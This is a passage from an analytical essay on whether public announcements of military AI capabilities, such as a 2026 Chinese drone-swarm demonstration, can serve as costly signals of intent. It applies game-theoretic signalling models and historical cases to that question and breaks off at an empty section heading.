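# Capability announcements as costly signals of intent in military AI competition

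## What a capability announcement could tell a rival

A capability announcement is any deliberate public disclosure of what a system can do, whether by statement, test result, demonstration, parade or release. States that compete in military AI make such announcements often, and their rivals study them to learn what the other side can do and what it intends to do. Political scientists use the theory of costly signalling to study the question of intent. A costly signal is a statement or action that a rival believes because a sender with different intentions would lose too much by copying it. It is an open question whether announcements of military AI can work this way.

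A Chinese drone-swarm demonstration shows the difficulty. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster, CCTV, released footage of a system named Atlas, which carries the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the system identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on a test range, then launched a swarm that struck it. One launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, and a single operator can control up to 96.

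A foreign analyst can learn a fair amount about ability from this. At three-second intervals, a vehicle takes a little under two and a half minutes to launch a full load, and a 96-drone swarm needs at least two vehicles, which an enemy could look for and hit. But the Chinese side chose the range, the targets and the camera angles, and CCTV's account mentions no jamming or air defences. Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an analysis for the US think tank FPRI, gave CETC's claims some credence because Chinese civilian firms had made similar ones, though one set of claims is weak evidence for another. CETC has itself been frank about the gaps. According to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, its research institute wrote in September that looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective, and listed tactical innovation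 against an adversary among the things its engineers were still exploring.

Analysts can learn much less about intention from the footage. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) treated it as one of the clearest public looks so far at how China intends to use swarms, but that is intention in a narrow sense, closer to doctrine. An analyst in Taipei or Washington also wants to know whether Beijing would fight over Taiwan if challenged, and whether it would press its advantage if swarms ever gave it one. A government determined to fight would have reason to release this footage, but so would one that hoped to frighten its neighbours and was unwilling to fight. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* makes the same point with the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy could not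 learn how far the Soviet Union was willing to go by counting the missiles in Cuba, and military scholars quoted in the article considered that his central question.

### The forms an announcement takes

Atlas reached the world as a filmed demonstration. Other announcements give outsiders more to look at, or less:

- A statement offers only words. The Chinese arms maker NORINCO, for instance, claims that its Hurricane 3000 microwave weapon can stop small drones at up to three kilometres, as Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, report.
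- A published test result adds a trial and usually a number. In January 2026 CCTV disclosed a test in which, it said, one soldier could control more than 200 drones.
- In a live demonstration, observers watch the system work under conditions that its owner has picked. Bahk (2026), in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*, describes a South Korean exercise in which an AI system recommended weapons before a battalion commander ordered the strikes.
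- A parade proves that the hardware exists. It proves little about software, which is where most of an AI system's ability lies. The Hurricane 3000 rolled through Beijing in September 2025.
- A release puts the system on the market or in public hands, so that outsiders may get to try it. Singsit (2026), in *SIRBAI unveils AI-driven drone swarm technology at UMEX 2026*, covers one such launch by a company at a trade show.
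- Use in combat shows how a system performs against people who are trying to defeat it. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, cite Ukraine's use of Palantir's MetaConstellation software to direct long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Combat use counts as an announcement only if the user chooses to publicise it.

Leaders' declarations of ambition do not count as capability announcements. Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in Mishra et al.), but he disclosed nothing about what any Russian system could do.

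### Why states cannot simply say what they intend

A government cannot reliably convince a rival of its intentions just by stating them. The standard explanation comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fight even though war is costly for both sides and so, under broad conditions, some settlement exists that both would prefer. Part of his answer is that each government has private information, meaning facts about its forces or its willingness to fight that the other side cannot observe, and a reason to misstate it. Resolve is the willingness to bear the costs of fighting over a stake. Game theorists use the word "type" for the hidden trait that a rival is trying to learn, such as whether a state is resolved or bluffing.

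In the model behind the argument, state A seizes a share $x$ of some territory, and state B either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. If A would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost B the equivalent of a share $c_B$, then B will accept any seizure up to $p + c_B$. In an invented example, the two sides are evenly matched, so $p$ is 0.5, and A does not know whether B's cost of fighting is 0.1 (B is resolved) or 0.3 (B is irresolute). A can take 0.6 and be certain of peace, or take 0.8, which an irresolute B will accept but a resolved B will fight over. If war would also cost A 0.1, A does better on average by taking 0.8 whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be irresolute. A will then take 0.8, and war will break out if B is in fact resolved.

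Now suppose B can send A a message before A makes its demand. If A would demand less from a state that called the territory vital, B would call it vital whether or not it would fight for it. A therefore learns nothing and makes the demand it would have made anyway, so the risk of war doesn't change. A message like this is called cheap talk because sending it carries no penalty, whether it is true or false.

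Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not stand for Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it barely changed opinion in Berlin, where the state secretary, Jagow, had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he backed Austria, because open support would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may have delayed a stronger British warning until 29 July.

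Governments understate their capabilities as well as exaggerate them. They may keep a weapon secret because revealing it would leave them militarily vulnerable or spoil a first strike. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from the lack of an announcement that a government lacks a capability.

Fearon allowed that words can matter, because a state that expects many similar disputes can build a reputation worth protecting, and because cheap talk can affect some kinds of bargaining. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, cites an episode from the 1870s in which the Tsar expected Germany to promise neutrality if Russia attacked Austria. Bismarck let it be known that Germany would not permit a "death-blow" to Austria, and by one Russian diplomat's account that warning was why Russia dropped the idea of war. Still, observers are usually advised not to infer intent from costless actions.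 As the political scientist Yarhi-Milo summarises the reasoning, a state with benign plans and a state with malign ones could both take such an action, so it is no evidence of either.

### When the temptation runs the other way

In Fearon's model, both sides know that they are in dispute, and B wants to look tougher than it is. Often, though, a state's problem is that a rival fears it too much. In a security dilemma, one state arms to make itself safer and thereby makes another less safe. To a rival, a swarm bought to repel a landing may look much like a swarm bought to support one. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes how misplaced distrust of this kind can lead states with compatible goals into conflict. A state in this position needs to offer reassurance, which means convincing a rival that it will not exploit an advantage over that rival.

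An aggressive government that is not yet ready to act also gains by imitating a restrained one, since its rivals will then put off arming or forming alliances against it. It therefore understates how much it would fight for, while a bluffing government overstates it. The same government can be tempted to do both at once. Yoder's example is the United States and China, which bargain over Taiwan while the United States remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider international order.

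Even a single threat has to include an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot, a point Yoder takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, applies this to AI and finds that autonomy may make a threat more credible but may also ruin the assurance if the rival doubts that anyone could call the weapons off. Hosford quotes CETC engineers boasting on Chinese state television that their drones could "operate entirely on their own without human controls." That claim could impress a rival but also make it less inclined to trust any promise that came with it.

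### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis had addressed the problem of believable evidence a generation earlier in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which distinguished signals from indices. Signals are statements or actions that carry a message because sender and receiver both understand the intended meaning, and a liar can send them about as easily as an honest state can. Indices are evidence that an observer believes because it is hard to fake. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of Jervis, describes them as too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to counterfeit. The "costly signals" of later writers are closer to Jervis's indices than to his signals.

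The Atlas footage contains both signals and indices, in Jervis's terms. The claim that one operator can control 96 drones is a signal, because anyone could make it. A drone striking a vehicle is closer to an index, although the people who staged the trial had plenty of opportunity to make the result look better than it was. Jervis was as interested in how states manipulate indices as in how they read them. The strike is also an index of ability rather than intention. An index of intention would have to be something that a bluffing government, or an aggressive one pretending to be restrained, would be unwilling to do.

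### The case for announcements, in five premises

Some analysts think governments can meet this standard in AI. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argued in 2023 that policymakers should use costly signals to make their intentions credible and prevent miscalculation. It sorted the costs by when the sender incurs them and whether it can recover them. Most of its examples are commitments to test, register or verify AI systems. It also urged leaders to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. This argument supports the claim that a capability announcement can itself convince a rival of a state's intentions only if five premises also hold.

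1. The announcement costs the sender something. The price may be money, political standing or the military value of a secret. Fearon listed building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and risking punishment at home as the common ways of putting a price on a foreign-policy statement. Without any price, the announcement is cheap talk.

2. A state with other intentions would not pay that cost. The size of the bill matters less than who would refuse it. Yoder puts the condition precisely: the signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, and need not be costly to the honest one. If a bluffing government would pay for the same display just as readily, a rival learns only that the government could afford it.

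3. The rival can see that the claim is true and the cost real. A government may have been honest and paid dearly, but a rival that suspects staged footage, or cannot observe the sacrifice, has no reason to change its mind. Lonergan thinks that AI's opacity and the incentives for secrecy make this kind of revealing especially hard.

4. What the announcement reveals is intention and not only ability. There is a school of thought, which Yarhi-Milo calls the capabilities thesis, that tells states to judge an adversary's intentions partly by its armaments, and by significant changes in them above all. On that view the gap between ability and intention is narrow. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, sees a wider one for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Because a state can cheaply turn a civilian model to military use, Hickey argues, others find it difficult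 to tell why the state is developing one.

5. The intention will last until the capability matters. Leaders change, and so do their opportunities. Yoder points out that a rising state may cooperate because others can still constrain it, and that this is poor evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. Fearon had a name for the underlying trouble, the commitment problem: two states may both want a bargain that one of them will later have reason to break. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, rates this a bigger source of danger than private information in the period before some state builds superintelligent AI.

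The argument depends on all five premises. A government might make a large sacrifice that no bluffer would make, in full view of its rivals, and prove only that its drones work. Or it might prove that it has no hostile intentions toward a neighbour, then be replaced by a government that does. The fifth premise is also harder to satisfy for some messages than for others. A show of resolve in a crisis has to remain true for days or weeks, whereas a show of restraint has to remain true until the sender is strong enough to go back on it.

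## What makes a signal costly

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the basic account of how a cost can reveal a hidden trait. An employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the firm and others are worth 2. All would claim to be worth 2, so the employer looks at their education instead. In the model, education teaches nothing useful, but an amount $y$ of it costs the weaker applicants $y$ in money and effort and the stronger ones only $y/2$.

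Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold $y^*$, and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant who studies up to the threshold nets $2 - y^*$, which is less than 1 if $y^*$ is above 1. A stronger applicant nets $2 - y^*/2$, which is more than 1 if $y^*$ is below 2. So if the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the stronger applicants study, and the employer finds that educated applicants are worth 2. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes stronger applicants study more without making the signal more accurate.

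The same model also has outcomes in which education reveals nothing. Suppose half the applicants are weak, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is one of them. Applicants with 0.4 units get the average wage of 1.5, while those with less get 1. Weak and strong applicants will then both get the 0.4 units, because they would be worse off with less. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal. A customary military parade could survive for the same reason, if a government that cancelled it would look weak.

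### The separating condition

Carried over to a crisis, the condition has two halves. Let $b$ be what a state gains if its rival believes the signal, compared with not sending it, and let $c$ be what the signal costs that state. The signal separates a resolved state from a bluffer if

$$b_{\text{resolved}} > c_{\text{resolved}} \quad \text{and} \quad b_{\text{bluffer}} < c_{\text{bluffer}}.$$

For a signal to show resolve, a resolved state must gain by sending it and a bluffer must lose by copying it. Slantchev (2014) stresses in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on crisis bargaining, that the bluffer must lose even if the bluff would work perfectly. A state that would gain from a successful bluff has a reason to try one.

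A high cost alone therefore doesn't make a signal credible. In Spence's model, both groups gain the same amount from being believed, but the signal costs one group more. In a crisis, both types may instead face the same cost, while one values what is at stake more. Either difference can separate the types if it is large enough and there is a signal whose cost only one type would accept. Spence shows that such a signal may not exist. If applicants can get education only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, 1 unit is too little to deter the weaker group, and 3 units cost the stronger group more than it would gain. Education then can't separate the groups, even though it still costs the stronger group less. Governments may face the same difficulty, since a weapons test is hard to divide into smaller steps.

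In a hypothetical crisis, a state stages a military display, and its rival will yield a disputed island if it takes the display as proof of resolve. Gaining the island is worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to a bluffer, which cares less about it. Both types would stage a display that costs 3, and neither would stage one that costs 12. At any cost between 4 and 10, only the resolved state has a reason to go ahead. At a cost of 5, it would gain a net 5, while a bluffer would lose 1 even if the bluff succeeded.

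If the display also brings each type 3 in prestige, whether or not the rival yields, its price is still 5 but its net cost is only 2. A bluffer that copied it successfully would come out 2 ahead, so the rival can no longer treat the display as proof. To separate the types again, the price would have to rise to between 7 and 13.

Spence noted in a footnote to the 1973 paper that education may also bring enjoyment or status, which the applicant should count as benefits. Spence added that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. An analyst estimating what a display cost its sender therefore has to subtract any other benefits the sender got from it. The Atlas footage, for example, presumably helped the reputations of CETC and the armed forces, whatever Beijing intends to do about Taiwan.

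A signal can also separate states by the wrong trait. Spence pointed out that education may be informative for some jobs but not others, because its cost may track only some kinds of ability. Slantchev reports that Israel dropped paint bombs on Egypt's Aswan Dam during the 1973 war, and treats the raid as an unmistakable revelation of capability. An air force unable to destroy the dam could not have done this, so the raid was good evidence that Israel could flood the Nile valley. But it did not show that Israel was willing to, because a government that would never have ordered the flooding could have staged the same raid.

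### A signal that separates only partly

A signal that fails the condition may still make war less likely, as a game in Slantchev's notes shows. A challenger gets 10 if the defender yields, −10 if the challenger backs down, and 0 if it leaves things as they are. If the defender resists, a tough challenger will fight and a weak one will back down. The defender doesn't know which type it faces, and would rather yield than fight a tough challenger.

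In one version of Slantchev's model, escalating the crisis costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. The prize is worth 10, so a weak challenger never escalates. When the defender sees escalation, it knows that the challenger is tough and gives way without a war. Slantchev then cuts the weak challenger's cost to 7, so that a successful bluff earns it 3. If the defender was already more than 80 per cent sure that the challenger was tough, both types now escalate and the defender yields to both. If it was less sure, weak challengers sometimes bluff and the defender sometimes resists.

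When escalation is costly, weak challengers bluff exactly as often as they would if it were costless. But the defender resists only 3 times in 20, compared with 10 times in 20 when escalation is costless, because less resistance is enough to discourage a costly bluff. War breaks out only when the defender resists a tough challenger, so the risk of war falls by 70 per cent.

This benefit is more modest than proof of intent, but it may be more realistic to expect from an announcement. It depends on the defender knowing roughly what escalation would cost each type. Both players know these costs in the game, but a government watching a rival's drone test would have to guess them.

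### Sinking costs and tying hands

Education is costly for both strong and weak applicants, though less so for the strong. A car warranty, by contrast, lets an honest manufacturer prove that its cars are reliable while spending almost nothing. Slantchev notes that the maker of a reliable car can offer a ten-year warranty because it will seldom have to pay for repairs, while the maker of a bad car can't afford to offer the same.

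Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, drew a similar distinction for governments. A government sinks costs when it takes an action that has an immediate, irrecoverable cost but does not change how inclined it is to fight later. It ties its hands when it makes backing down in future more costly, usually through a public commitment. Audience costs are the penalties that voters, other elites or foreign governments impose on a leader who breaks that commitment. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the older idea of gaining credibility by giving up options to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to defend distant allies believable.

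Tying hands is attractive to an honest state. Yoder explains that a pure tied-hands signal costs such a state nothing, because a state that means to keep its commitment will never incur the penalty for breaking it. Honest and dishonest senders both bear a sunk cost. An honest state may decide that proving its intent isn't worth that cost, and if honest states send only small signals, dishonest ones can copy them.

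Fearon modelled both methods and reached two main results. First, leaders in the models never bluff, meaning they never incur or create a cost and then fail to respond when challenged. Part of the reasoning is that a truly resolved leader would send a large signal, so a smaller one would reveal a lack of resolve. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and left open why this logic doesn't always stop them. Second, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

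The payoffs in Slantchev's notes help to explain that extra risk. Leave aside the cost of escalating, and suppose that a weak challenger has provoked a tough defender, one that would rather fight than yield. The challenger's payoff is −15 from war and −10 from backing down, so it backs down. But if its leader has publicly promised not to retreat, and breaking the promise would lower its payoff by a further 6, backing down is worth −16. A challenger that was bluffing will now fight.

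If the defender is weak, the challenger wins the dispute by making the promise, because the defender would now rather yield than face a certain war. A tough defender resists anyway, and the two states fight a war that the challenger would otherwise have avoided by backing down. The challenger takes that risk because it can't tell which kind of defender it faces. Sinking costs doesn't make it harder to back down, because the money is gone whether or not the leader fights.

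These results fit a crisis better than a long rivalry. In a passage that Yoder quotes, Fearon argued that leaders find it hard to tie their hands against unknown adversaries in a distant future, because both leaders and circumstances change. That may leave sunk costs as "the only feasible options." Competition in military AI is mostly a long rivalry, with occasional crises. If Fearon is right, a government that wants to show its long-term intentions may have to rely on sunk-cost signals, which are expensive even for honest states.

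### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two categories, sunk costs and tied-hands costs, leave some costs out. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, derives the full set of four by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word. The sender incurs a sunk cost now, whatever it does afterwards. It incurs a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek calls the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs.

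| | The cost is the same whatever the sender does later | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: building a base in an ally's territory | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters before a threatened war |
| **The sender pays later** | Installment cost: keeping the base running | Tied-hands cost: publicly pledging to defend the ally |

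The nuclear weapons that the United States keeps in Europe illustrate the difference between sunk and installment costs. Quek argues that they would hardly affect the outcome of a nuclear war, since the United States can strike from long range, but that they help show its commitment to the host countries. Building special storage inside existing air bases was a sunk cost of $384 million in total. Keeping the weapons at a single base is an installment cost, which Quek roughly estimates at about $260 million a year. The United States and the host country also live with a continuing risk of accidents.

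This distinction matters for announcements because a government that announces a base has not yet built it. Quek notes that the construction bill is therefore an installment cost at that point. It becomes a sunk cost only when the government pays it. A later government might cancel the project, so the sender may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes that the payments will continue. An announced ten-year programme to buy autonomous weapons would have the same weakness. A rival would have to judge both whether the money would be spent and what spending it would prove.

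A sender recovers part of a reducible cost if it does what it said it would do, which makes following through less costly. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money at once but save lives if war comes, so a government that carries out its threat to fight recovers some of its outlay, while one that was bluffing and backs down recovers nothing. Quek also describes how a government can buy weapons in advance that it would need in a war anyway, or raise taxes for defence and regain its popularity if a war later makes the decision look wise. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more believable even when they were low.

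Quek suggests that shelters may show resolve with less added risk of war than tying hands, since they do little to change who would win. They also reduce the losses a state would suffer in a war, which makes its threats more credible but would undermine a promise not to attack. To reassure its rival, a state would need a cost it could recover by holding back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests placing assets in escrow, which the state would forfeit if it broke its commitment not to exploit a lead in AI.

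Quek's scheme is complete in the limited sense that those two yes-or-no questions allow only four kinds of cost. But the answers are not always clear-cut. A bill that a future government could refuse to pay is partly conditional, as Quek accepts, and a stockpile of weapons might count as a sunk cost or a reducible one depending on how much of it a war would use. The scheme also does not identify who would refuse to bear a given cost, so each of the four kinds still has to meet the separating condition and could fail to do so.

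### Why real signals mix them

Troop mobilisation is the usual example of a sunk cost, yet Fearon himself thought pure cases were rare. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. It sinks costs because the state pays for it however the crisis ends, and it ties the state's hands because it improves the chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. When Slantchev put both effects into a single model, bluffing became possible, contrary to the results of models of pure signals.

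Mobilisation can also involve the other kinds of cost. A leader who mobilises in public may suffer politically for standing the troops down. Keeping them in the field costs money each week. If mobilising early is cheaper than rushing to do it later, a state that ends up fighting recovers part of the expense. A rival would have to work out how large each cost was and how much it would have deterred a bluffer.

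Quek argues that Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba during the Cuban Missile Crisis carried weight because it combined several costs. Jervis had been puzzled by its effect, since it could have been a bluff. Kennedy announced the blockade publicly, which put his reputation at stake, and he warned of "many months of sacrifice", which implied continuing costs and risks. In the same speech he said that the families of American personnel had left the Guantanamo base that day. Evacuating them was inconvenient but would reduce American losses if fighting began, which makes it a reducible cost.

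There is some evidence that Moscow noticed signs of this last kind. Before Khrushchev wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. But he also learned that US forces had gone to a higher state of alert, and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an attack on Cuba was close. Nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced his decision to write. It is also easy, after a crisis has ended well, to find some cost in almost anything a leader did. To show that the cost made the signal credible, a historian would need evidence that a bluffing Kennedy would not have accepted it.

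### The four kinds applied to AI

CSET's 2023 brief on AI and costly signals uses the same four categories and assigns AI policies to each. The right-hand column of the table lists the brief's main examples.

| Kind of cost | AI policies that CSET places under it |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Unilateral policy statements on AI; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test and evaluate models |
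| Sunk | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms; large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Investment in more interpretable models; commitments to help develop AI investment standards; alternative design principles for AI-enabled systems |

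The list shows that governments have many ways to make their statements about AI costly, but it puts some of them in debatable categories. A licensing regime costs money for as long as it operates, with companies perhaps bearing much of the expense, and a government can repeal it, so it looks at least as much like an installment cost as a sunk one. A vote in a multilateral body ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for acting differently later. CSET also defines costly signals in general as statements or actions that cost the sender something if it backs down or breaks its promise. That describes tied hands well, but sunk and installment costs also fall on senders that keep their promises.

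The harder test of a signal is whether a state with other intentions would refuse to bear its cost. CSET counts investment in interpretable models, AI systems whose workings people can inspect and understand, as a reducible cost because the sender can offset the expense over time. But an army planning an attack would also benefit from software that its officers could understand. If the aggressive state recovers its money as the restrained one does, the investment fails to distinguish them, like the display that brought prestige to both types. The same doubt applies to test facilities, which are useful to any military that wants its weapons to work. Such an investment could separate the two states only if the restrained one gained more from it, or if it came with conditions that an aggressive state would find hard to accept, such as admitting foreign inspectors.

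One of CSET's three case studies covers capability announcements, specifically companies' releases of large language models. But the policies in the table are mostly commitments and investments, so they support the idea of costly signalling in AI more directly than they support the claim that showing off a capability reveals intent. If a government promises to keep a human in charge of every strike, its rivals can hold it to that promise. Footage of a swarm hitting a truck contains no such promise, so it does little to tie the government's hands. Unless the government adds one, the cost of the signal has to come from what it spent on the display or what it gave away by making it.

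## What a state pays to reveal a military AI capability

Only costs that a government could have avoided by keeping quiet can make an announcement a costly signal. Armed forces spend heavily on autonomous weapons, but that spending usually doesn't count, because an army that wants a drone swarm will buy one whether or not foreigners ever see it. Suppose a swarm costs $500 million to develop, and footage of it helps a rival build a jammer that makes the swarm worth $50 million less in a war. The announcement then cost $50 million, and the $500 million is evidence only that the government wanted a swarm. The main exception is a system that a government builds to display, because it would not have spent the development money without the display.

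Disclosure can even save a state more than it costs, because secrecy is expensive. According to Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for the US think tank CSBA, secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber. The US Air Force kept the F-117, a smaller stealth aircraft, at a new $200 million base in Nevada. Secrecy also hinders planning and training. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe classified war games whose players learn nothing about a secret weapon and have to trust that it will work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may perform badly in battle if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Ending the secrecy removes these burdens, so an analyst should subtract the savings from the cost of the announcement.

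In the early 1950s, the strategist Bernard Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* separated demonstrations of intention, which often carry political risks, from demonstrations of capability, which usually don't. The drawback of showing a capability is that an opponent learns something useful. The first premise of the case for announcements is that they cost the sender something. If Brodie is right, that depends mainly on what the rival can do with the information.

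### Countermeasures

A rival's most direct response to a revealed capability is to find a defence. Brodie thought a government should rarely show off a weapon that an opponent could counter quickly. Chlorine gas was extremely effective when an army first used it in the First World War, but the other side soon found protection. A long-range bomber was better suited to display, because an enemy that knew about it would still struggle to stop it.

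The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) developed this idea into a theory of when states disclose their secrets. *Conceal or Reveal?* deals with what they call clandestine capabilities, which exploit a weakness that the adversary could repair if it knew about it. A technique for disabling missiles through a flaw in their software, for example, may become worthless once the adversary learns of it, whereas a new tank would still work. According to the theory, whether a state reveals such a capability depends on how easily the state could replace it and how well the adversary could respond.

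| | The adversary could respond quickly | The adversary would respond slowly or badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner has no good substitute** | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| **The owner has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

In their 2017 article, Green and Long gave an example of each extreme. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have found it slow and expensive to change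 their communications system.

The main evidence for the theory comes from the hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Long described the case in a podcast by International Security (2021), the journal that published the theory. In the 1960s the US Navy was good at tracking these submarines, which gave Washington a warning of major war that it could not easily get elsewhere. American officials also expected that the Soviet Union could fix the problem if it learned how well the Navy could track its submarines, so they guarded the secret closely. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, a member of the US Navy, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union developed missiles with much longer ranges and moved its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them.

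The United States recovered some of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and in the 1980s its admirals discussed the subject far more openly, including in testimony to Congress. By then, Washington was confident that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quieter submarines even if it knew why it needed them. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that "the mountain" of American military and industrial power was too high to climb.

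The Walker leak is useful evidence because Washington did not choose it, and its consequences give some idea of what the United States might have lost through a voluntary disclosure. The leak may not explain the whole Soviet response, since Holmes points out that longer-range missiles also let Moscow act on an old preference for defence. The effect of the openness of the 1980s is harder to judge. Long considers it fairly effective in shaping the competition, but a navy that could not build quiet submarines would have been at a disadvantage whether or not American admirals talked about it.

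The theory is awkward for the idea of costly signalling, because a government that follows it will reveal the capabilities whose loss would hurt it least. The American testimony may have been good evidence of ability, and it may have discouraged Moscow from competing, but Washington gave it when it expected to lose little by doing so. Green and Long also describe how a government can lose even less by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

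A government could instead reveal a fragile capability that it has no substitute for and lose a great deal by doing so, but its rival might still doubt that the sacrifice was real. Mahnken recommends that the United States consider demonstrating weapons that are losing their usefulness, and technologies that led nowhere, so that competitors waste money on countering them. A rival that has read this advice will wonder whether any secret weapon on display is one its owner has already given up on.

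### Who loses most when a secret gets out

The second premise, that a state with other intentions would not accept the cost, has a different problem, which is that the wartime value of a secret matters most to a government that expects to fight. If $w$ is the chance that a state will later fight a war in which it needs the weapon, and $L$ is how much less useful the weapon will be once the enemy has prepared for it, then disclosure costs that state $wL$ on average. A resolved state will often have a higher $w$ than a bluffer, so disclosure will often cost the honest state more.

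Revealing a weapon can fail to show resolve, as in the previous section's example of a disputed island worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to a bluffer. Suppose $L$ is 10, and the chance of a later war is 60 per cent for the resolved state and 10 per cent for the bluffer. The expected loss from revealing the weapon is then 6 for the resolved state and only 1 for the bluffer. If the rival would yield the island to any state that revealed such a weapon, both types would reveal it, and the rival would learn nothing about resolve. The bluffer would be deterred if its expected loss were also 6. That could happen with a weapon that both types need equally, such as one that protects their own cities, since a government that would never fight for the island might well fight for its capital.

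Losing the secret also affects whether the state will follow through. It weakens a threat, because the sender suffers most if it carries out the threat against an enemy that has prepared. A tied-hands cost, by contrast, strengthens a threat because the sender bears it only if it backs down. Losing the secret does strengthen a promise not to attack, since a government that has given up surprise would fare worse if it broke the promise.

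The loss of surprise is probably the best reason to think that disclosure can help distinguish states with different intentions. A government planning a surprise attack would be reluctant to warn its victim about the weapon it meant to use, while one that hoped to prevent a war might accept the loss. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described a similar policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." But the same government may do both with different weapons, as Work's did. Brodie also saw that an aggressor might reveal a formidable weapon to make an opponent yield without a fight. Disclosure can therefore be evidence that a state is not planning a surprise attack with that weapon, but it doesn't show whether the state means to defend itself or to intimidate its neighbours.

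Revealing a capability may not show confidence either. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, which uses formal models and historical cases to study disclosure during crises, lists making up for weakness on the battlefield as one reason to reveal a secret capability.

### Copying

A disclosure can also help a rival build the same capability. Brodie thought that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. When the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, it gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to copy the weapon and showed how much Washington valued strategic bombing. After that, secrecy could do little more than delay the first Soviet bomb and make it less efficient than the American one.

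In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog pressed Green and Long on the risk that disclosure will help technology spread. This matters to the theory because a state may accept losing a weapon's surprise value but still not want others to have the weapon. The submarine case suggests one limit to this worry. The Soviet Union learned that its submarines were too easy to find, but for years it could not build quiet enough ones. Brodie likewise saw a wide gap between knowing that a weapon exists and having the blueprints, production methods and test results needed to make it.

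How much a state loses when a rival copies its weapon depends partly on which side has more use for it. In Brodie's example, the United States would have been unwise to show Moscow a revolutionary submarine, because Moscow could hope to copy it and needed submarines more. That loss would have come from geography and the structure of the two fleets, so accepting it would have revealed little about American intentions. A state that planned to exploit a long lead would have more to lose from copying than one with no such plan. But a peaceful state that feared its neighbour would also be reluctant to help it arm.

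Even a costly disclosure can lose its value as a signal when disclosure is customary. For most of the nineteenth century, governments kept few secrets about new weapons. The German arms maker Krupp invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to watch trials on a range that the German government provided. After Krupp developed a new kind of armour plate in 1895, all the world's navies were using it on new ships within three years. Germany's Admiral Tirpitz was content to let richer countries pay for experiments with submarines, because he expected Germany to benefit from the results. Because almost all governments gave away valuable technology, a foreign observer could not have used openness to tell a peaceful government from an aggressive one.

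### When the sender wants a reaction

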